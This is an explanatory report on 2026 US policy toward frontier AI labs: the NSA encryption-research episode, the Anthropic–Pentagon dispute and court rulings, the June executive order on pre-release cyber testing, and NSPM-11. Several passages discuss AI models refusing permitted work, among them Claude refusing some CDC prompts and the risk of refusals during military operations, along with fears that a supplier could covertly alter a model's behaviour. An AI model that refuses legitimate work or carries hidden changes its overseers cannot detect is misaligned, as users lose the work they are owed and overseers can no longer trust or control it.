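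On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that talks had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. By his account, this alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the labs to pause the work. It was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research and use it.

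VandeHei named no sources for these claims. Constantin (2026) summarised his report in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* and noted that her publication had not verified it. She also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to state hackers. This makes the fear of theft plausible but does not confirm that officials acted on it.

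The NSA replied two days later, telling Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with the labs because foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In the remarks Lotz quotes, the agency confirmed a general fear of foreign spying on the labs but did not mention China or the encryption research.

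The denial is also broader than the claim. An agency could ask companies to pause one narrow line of research and still truthfully say that it was not slowing technology down. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography work. VandeHei had also attributed the request to the administration, so both accounts could be accurate.

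Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a request either, but their joint statement defends continuing the research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) interpreted this as an answer to people who want to restrict such work. The companies might have written it because officials had asked for a pause, but they could also have been responding to outside critics who were proposing restrictions.

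Goldwasser's argument is strong for the early stage of the research. Defenders will spend money on replacing a system only once they learn that it is weaker than they thought, and a Chinese laboratory could find the same mathematics. The argument is weaker once everyone has agreed to replace the system. Defenders would then learn little they need to know from turning a theoretical weakness into a working attack, and the attack would be very valuable to steal. A pause at that point could be reasonable even for someone who thinks cryptography should normally be tested in the open.

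VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, government review of frontier models is much less voluntary in practice than it is on paper. The NSA's general denial doesn't settle whether he is, because the agency didn't address any particular model.

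## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

Outsiders know far more about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon than about how the NSA handles unreleased models, because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its reasons in court. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In this 59-page decision of August 27, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case.

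### Two limits and a new policy

Before the dispute, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trustworthy supplier. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security customers. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without a human decision.

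Anthropic could enforce these two bans only through its contracts. It could not see what the military asked Claude. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but the company had no access to the scores and the software could not intervene. If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic might well have learned of it from press reports.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

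Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made the demand a rule for every supplier. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy in a memorandum he signed. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In the same paragraph, he banned models with ideological "tuning", and so appears to treat limits on weapons and political bias as the same kind of defect. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, later set its own contract rules.

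In the strategy, Hegseth also called for the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely on the grounds that its model was not yet reliable enough, an argument Hegseth had in effect already rejected.

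### From deadline to designation

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft contract language by email from December 4 to March 4. Lin describes the negotiations as consistently respectful, but the tone was worse in public. Amodei warned about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in his January essay and in a New York Times interview, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

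Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's product from its own systems and its contractors' work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

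At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

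Michael wrote a four-page assessment of the risk afterwards, on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received its notices on March 4. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) says that it did not receive the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it sued.

On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

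The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to March 5, while the appeals court dates it to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with Trump's post. The Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built the nuclear classifier with the company, issued stop-work orders.

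More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions. One partner switched to another company's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic estimated that it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

### What OpenAI agreed to

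OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. It accepted the any-lawful-use principle that Anthropic had refused, but as written, its announced limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons look much like Anthropic's.

Anthropic wanted a ban that applied even to lawful uses. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's limits mostly cover what the government already considers illegal, so they would weaken if Congress or the department's lawyers took a more permissive view. Google's later deal has even weaker limits, which experts think are unenforceable.

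OpenAI's deal also reportedly included a "safety layer", which suggests enforcement through software controls. Anthropic had no such control over Claude Gov. A technical control could in principle be more effective than a contractual promise that the supplier can't monitor, but that depends largely on who may change it, and the oversight section of OpenAI's contract is secret.

In a memo to staff on February 27, which The Information published on March 4, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer, so the accusation needs better evidence than his word. Still, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.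 Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges also filed briefs supporting the company.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's argument rests on democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws, and commanders answer to both for what the armed forces do, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, the law should decide which military uses are acceptable, and a supplier whose terms are stricter than the law is overruling people with a better claim to decide. This is a strong argument about who should make the rules. It doesn't show that the government had to do more than buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

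Michael also claimed that Anthropic's terms would interfere with operations, writing that the company was seeking "an operational veto". His main evidence is a meeting on December 4. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. If his account is right, the complaint is reasonable, because an officer with minutes to respond to an attack cannot wait for a company to answer a call. But the department would have needed to call only about the two banned uses. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in military decisions.

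Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or the model's performance. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

The rest of the argument concerns the technology. A buyer depends more on the supplier's good faith with a language model than with a conventional weapon, because engineers can examine a weapon's design, but a model's behaviour comes from training and nobody can determine it by inspecting the weights. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company answered that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The government did not dispute this and stopped making the claim. It kept a narrower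 one, that Anthropic might secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a later version before delivering it.

The risk that a model will refuse a request during a battle deserves more attention than the talk of sabotage that surrounded it, because a refusal would do the same damage whether or not anyone meant harm. Labs train models to refuse some requests. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody suspected malice.

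The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version with prompts that resemble real tasks. These tests only sample a model's behaviour, so they could miss a refusal that occurs in rare circumstances. Hegseth's strategy makes this more likely because staff must install each model within 30 days of its release, which leaves little time to study it. But OpenAI, Google and xAI also train every new version of their models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate.

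That left only Anthropic's attitude to set it apart. The Pentagon reasoned that because the company had publicly opposed some uses, it had a motive to build its opposition into the product. But a supplier planning sabotage would be foolish to announce its objections and risk the contract. If the Pentagon is worried about hidden resistance, a lab that accepts any terms without objecting should worry it at least as much.

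Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better case for the Pentagon by leaving out sabotage. He works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and filed the only outside brief that the docket lists in support of the government. He argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. Planners would be right to worry about that, and it is a good reason to end a contract, but it only weakly supports naming the supplier as a danger to the country.

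### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's argument for limiting the use of its models in weapons is about reliability. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits were based on the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. Reliability matters more for weapons than for intelligence summaries because a mistaken strike can't be reversed, while an analyst can check a summary for errors. Manufacturers often know their products' faults better than buyers do, and aircraft makers routinely set limits on speed and load.

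However, an aircraft maker publishes its test data, and the buyer can decide to exceed the aircraft's limits in an emergency. The Pentagon could reply that it tests Claude itself and is better placed to judge how much error is acceptable in battle. An argument from reliability also weakens as models improve, so by itself it supports a ban that the two sides review with each new version, rather than a permanent one.

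On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. The government can legally buy records of where people's phones have been. In the past, agencies lacked the staff to read millions of these records and connect them with other data, which gave people some protection that the law did not provide. An AI model can do that work, so the government could carry out what most people would call mass surveillance even if every step were lawful.

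This is a good argument for changing the law. It is harder to defend as a reason for a company to set the missing rule itself, especially a company that sells to the same government for other secret work. Anthropic can answer that its ban applied only to its own product. Congress could still write any rule it liked, and the Pentagon could use a different model.

The last argument for Anthropic's position, and the simplest and hardest to dispute, is that a supplier may turn down a customer's terms. This holds even if Anthropic was wrong about weapons and surveillance. The argument would be weaker if the Pentagon had only one possible supplier or if every lab insisted on the same ban, because a refusal would then determine what the military could do, but other labs were ready to sign in February 2026.

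### A shared belief and a conflict over control

Both sides thought Claude was important. Lin saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats, because the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. She also noted that in April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports indicated that the NSA had begun to use it.

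Hegseth's threats are easier to reconcile if his real concern was control. A military that relies on a product has reason to fear a supplier it can't command, especially when the product is very useful. He could remove the problem by compelling the supplier or by doing without it. On this reading, the designation was not irrational, though it was still a bad fit for the law, which is about sabotage.

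Anthropic also believed that AI was powerful, but it saw this as a reason to limit its use. The company thought its models could make surveillance far more effective and could kill people by mistake, so it wanted restrictions that a maker of office software would not ask for. A compromise was harder to reach because both sides thought the stakes were high.

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Instead, it excluded Anthropic's product, which is a weaker form of control over a strategic good than claiming it. The government had little need to compel Anthropic because several other labs were willing to sell.

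### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and each sends challenges to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, which began as a 2010 provision for the Pentagon | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
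| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Products | Technology for national security systems, excluding equipment that contractors acquire incidentally | Information technology more broadly, including technology embedded in other products |
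| Result | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

#### The California ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the older law, which Congress passed because it feared that foreign suppliers would slip malicious code into military systems. She read "sabotage" and "subvert" as covering secret acts, but Anthropic had stated its position openly, in contract talks and in the press. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

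Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and to explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He told six committees that no such measure was available but did not discuss any alternatives. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

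Lin found that Anthropic had a constitutional right to hear the accusations and answer them first, unless the matter was urgent. She relied partly on an August ruling by the Washington appeals court that Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, was entitled to such notice. Notice might have mattered in Anthropic's case, because the company could have explained at once that it had no access to installed models.

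Her most far-reaching finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo directly supports this finding. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

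The government replied that the refusal alone was the reason. This has some support, because Hegseth set the deadline two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he made the penalty depend on the contract. Lin answered that the company's criticism had been in the news for weeks by then. She also noted that the government now claimed to fear hidden changes to Claude no matter what the contract allowed, which would mean that signing could not have spared Anthropic the penalty. That inference is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, which offered to spare Anthropic if it signed. Her finding is stronger for the punishments that went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, because a fear of faulty military software cannot explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

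Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Lin also made clear that the Pentagon could use lawful means to stop buying from the company.

#### The Washington ruling

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war.

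On September 25, in case No. 26-1049, the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion, balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job as secretary, and he had not violated the law or the Constitution.

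The wording of the 2018 law helps the government, especially the word "manipulate". If the word is read in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", a supplier has to intend harm. If it covers any deliberate change in how a product works, motive hardly matters, and a lab that retrained its next model to refuse certain military tasks could be a supply chain risk even if it acted from conscience. The government had argued that Anthropic might manipulate its models in a way that undermined classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

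The broad reading of the law would solve a problem for the Pentagon, because soldiers need to know what their software will do, and a principled refusal can be as disruptive as a hostile one. But the reading is too broad, because every lab retrains its models and decides what they will refuse. Every lab could therefore fall under the law, and the secretary could choose which of them to exclude.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness". Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split did not follow party lines.

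The two decisions conflict less on procurement law than they seem to. Congress defined the risk differently in each statute, so one designation could be unlawful while the other was valid. Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which made the episode look more like punishment. The courts do disagree on the Constitution. Lin found violations of free speech and due process, and the D.C. Circuit found neither, according to the summary of the California case in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

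### What remains in force

The Pentagon can use a designation under the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its own purchases. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told contractors in March that the designation applies only to the department's procurements, but that its contract clause extends to every subcontractor. It also covers products in which the technology is embedded or incidental. A company that builds Claude into a logistics program would therefore have to remove it before selling the program to the Army.

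Lin's ruling allows civilian agencies to use Claude and defence contractors to use it for work unconnected with the military. She refused to delay her order by seven days, and the government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit was still pending in October.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nothing suggests "hostility or bad motive". The company also argued that Hegseth had denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

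As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with Lin over the Constitution gives the judges another reason to rehear this one. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again.

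## The presidential orders of June 2026 and the role of the NSA

While judges were still considering whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, President Trump signed two documents that matter to every AI lab. The executive order of June 2, 2026 covers what happens to new models with strong cyber capabilities before their release. NSPM-11, the memorandum of June 5, covers the AI that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use. Both documents are instructions to federal agencies, so neither by itself obliges a company to do anything.

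### The order of June 2

Much of the White House order is about the government's own defences. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military, intelligence and civilian networks. He told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse would stop teams from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, found it odd that the Treasury would run it and suggested that Bessent's influence might explain the choice.

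Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but the wording leaves it slightly unclear which determination that is. Read strictly, the director sets the threshold, and developers then ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model exceeds it. Commentators generally assume that the director decides both, as the lobbying firm BGR does in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In practice, whoever controls the classified tests will probably also decide whether a particular model exceeds the threshold.

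The threshold measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the labs. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and choose with officials which trusted partners get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer because the partners get the model first, though news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partners' early access.

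The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This rules out the "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, to which some officials had earlier compared their plans, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the disclaimer applies only to "this section" and leaves the government's powers under other laws intact. Neither June document mentions export controls, as Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

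### How the order changed after May

Trump had been due to sign an almost identical order on May 21, in front of technology executives. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying in. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and help China. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump then told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

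Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the May draft in full. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The only other notable change in the signed order, according to BGR, is whom the agencies must consult. The draft named the director of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The signed order names the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director, which puts a cabinet member between NIST's testers and the security agencies. The draft already included the disclaimer about licensing.

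Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 matters a lot to a lab. If model performance doubles every four months, as Rosen and Covino estimated, a 90-day wait takes up three-quarters of that period and a 30-day wait takes up a quarter. The shorter window also means testers have fewer models to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. The government could have had all six under review at once with a 90-day window, compared with about two with a 30-day window. Testers would have much less time for each model, however, and 30 days is short for finding out what a new model can do in the hands of a skilled user.

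The industry was less united against the order than Sacks's intervention suggests. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest companies told the administration that it could not put off a framework indefinitely, because their models kept getting more powerful. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters, as Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing mandatory.

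Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, since the government still sets the standard and fears remain that voluntary review will become compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein had defended the May version as about the mildest serious response available. They argued that without it, officials would still get early access to models, but through private channels and on terms that varied by case.

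### One imaginary model goes through review

Suppose a lab finishes training a model called Kestrel in early January. It wants to release Kestrel to trusted partners on March 1 and to the public on April 1.

The lab's own tests show that Kestrel can find flaws in well-protected software. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so the lab may not know the government's threshold and asks whether Kestrel is covered. Government testers run the classified benchmark. If Kestrel scores too low, the review ends and the lab can proceed as it chooses. In this example, the score is high enough, and the NSA director designates Kestrel a covered frontier model.

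The lab gives the government access on January 30, after the two sides agree on who may use Kestrel, how they will protect it from theft and what they may do with it. For the next 30 days, officials study what it can break into. They also work with the lab to draw up a list of partners, perhaps the maker of a common operating system, a payments network and an electricity company.

On March 1 the partners begin searching their own systems with Kestrel. Two of them find the same flaw in a program that both use. The clearinghouse can confirm the flaw once, ask the program's developer for a patch and get the patch to hospitals and water companies that never had access to Kestrel. If all goes well, most users have installed it by April 1, when anyone, including criminals, can buy access to Kestrel.

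Suppose that on February 20 the government's testers find that Kestrel can shut down a type of power station controller that will take a year to repair. The order gives them no power to delay the release. They can ask the lab to wait or add a filter, but the lab can refuse. The lab could also have avoided the process by never asking whether Kestrel was covered, since the order doesn't penalize labs for staying out or require them to tell the government that a model exists.

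A lab would still have reasons to cooperate. It may want government contracts, and it knows that officials can use other laws. It would also have a hard time explaining itself if Kestrel later caused a blackout that testers had warned about. The process is legally voluntary, but the consequences of refusing depend largely on what officials are willing to do outside the process.

### What NSPM-11 requires

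Trump's White House memorandum NSPM-11 has four pillars. "Adoption" means that security agencies must make the best frontier models available to their staff "without delay". "Adaptation" means starting with commercial or open-source AI from several suppliers, and customising it or building something in-house where security or the task requires it. "Assurance" covers testing and control. "Accountability" means that agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for obeying the law.

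The assurance pillar contains the clearest response to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or by other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, so agencies will find the rule easiest to satisfy by installing models on computers they control. Claude may already have met much of this standard, since the government did not dispute that Anthropic could not access models the military had installed.

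The rule's effect on refusals is less clear. A model that refuses some requests from the day of delivery does not change afterwards, but it does prevent some uses. The memorandum does not include the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term, so a narrow limit in a contract might survive at a civilian-run intelligence agency even though Hegseth's strategy rules it out at the Pentagon. An official who wanted to exclude such limits could argue that they let the company "prevent use".

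Another provision requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy behind the pillars. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational need, testing or sharing threat intelligence, but must report each one to the White House in writing within 30 days.

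Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) highlights the "pattern of conduct" rule for the law firm's clients. The rule matters to them because the pillars cover so much. An agency could apply it to a lab that altered models without permission, or to one whose models the agency considered politically biased. The word "repeatedly" gives suppliers some protection, since a single disagreement should not be enough to trigger it.

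The rule is also legally easier to use than a supply chain risk designation. Hegseth had to argue that Anthropic posed a risk akin to sabotage, whereas the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience without accusing the supplier of anything. The supplier loses that contract but is not labeled a security threat. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, however, an agency would still violate the First Amendment if it ended contracts to punish a company for public criticism.

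### The NSA as the labs' protector

Trump also gave the agencies 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect their models. The NSA takes part through its AI Security Center. The memorandum names malicious distillation as one danger, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers, without access to the original's weights.

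The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff, and better physical and electronic security for data centres. The agencies can also offer joint research that companies could not do alone, and the kind of technical support that arms manufacturers receive. AI labs need this help. A lab can see a suspicious login, but it may take an intelligence agency to know that the spies behind it broke into a chip designer last month. A lab also has few lawful ways to find out that a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service.

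Personnel vetting is the most delicate of these. Many researchers at American labs were born abroad, and an agency that helps decide who may see a model's weights will influence whom the labs hire, even if the company makes the final decision. The memorandum does not specify how vetting would work or whether a rejected employee could appeal. By December the NSA was publicly describing its work with the labs against foreign spies, so at least part of the plan had begun.

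### NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced

NSPM-11 rescinds Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The White House's *Fact Sheet* calls the older document outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The second charge is hard to support as stated, because the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, two months into Trump's term, and its reliance on Claude grew under the officials who later complained about that reliance.

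The table compares the two documents, using AGORA's copy of the 2024 text.

| | Memorandum of October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Use powerful AI "with appropriate safeguards" to achieve security objectives | Secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" |
| Pace | "Responsible speed" | Frontier models available "without delay" |
| Testing | A civilian office is the main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models, and other agencies add classified tests | The Pentagon, through the NSA director, and the intelligence director write standard tests for national security AI |
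| Rights | Human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety, including in voluntary tests of models | The Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law, with bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Staff | Attracting skilled foreigners is a national security priority | Special hiring and pay, and a "strategic reserve" of outside AI experts |

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. That is a fair summary, though Biden's officials also warned that the country would fall behind if it was slow to use AI. The two administrations differ more on rights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump had paid only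 "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little because such surveillance is already illegal, and it does not address Anthropic's worry about what agencies can lawfully do with purchased data.

Several important parts of the new policy were unfinished when Trump signed it. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered a classified annex by the same deadline. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was putting Americans at risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

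### The unpublished framework

The government began reviewing models before the framework was in place. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and that Google said on July 21 it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The day after the GPT-5.6 release, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quoted Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, as saying there was "far too much confusion" about the vetting process, for both the country and the developers.

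On August 3 a White House official announced that the agencies had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Officials did not publish the framework, although the order leaves it unclassified and classifies the benchmark and the threshold. The White House official said that leaving something unclassified did not commit the administration to "broadcast" it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

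Coleman (2026) has since written in *Coleman's AI Policy Update* that the framework excludes open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and that officials encouraged companies to share their covered proprietary models as close to public release as possible. If that is accurate, it makes the review easier for companies to accept but much less useful. Testers who see a model only just before its release have little time to get problems fixed. Open-weight models most need testing before release because, unlike proprietary models, they can't be withdrawn if they turn out to be dangerous, yet they would be exempt. They may have been excluded simply because many come from Chinese developers, who would not submit them anyway.

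Outsiders still do not know how officials and labs choose trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. Who is chosen matters to American allies, whose banks and power companies run much of the same software, and to competing security companies, since one that gets a powerful model two months early can sell a better product. Critics in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company outside the briefings might also have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

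Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy had also criticised the secrecy, and in early September *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

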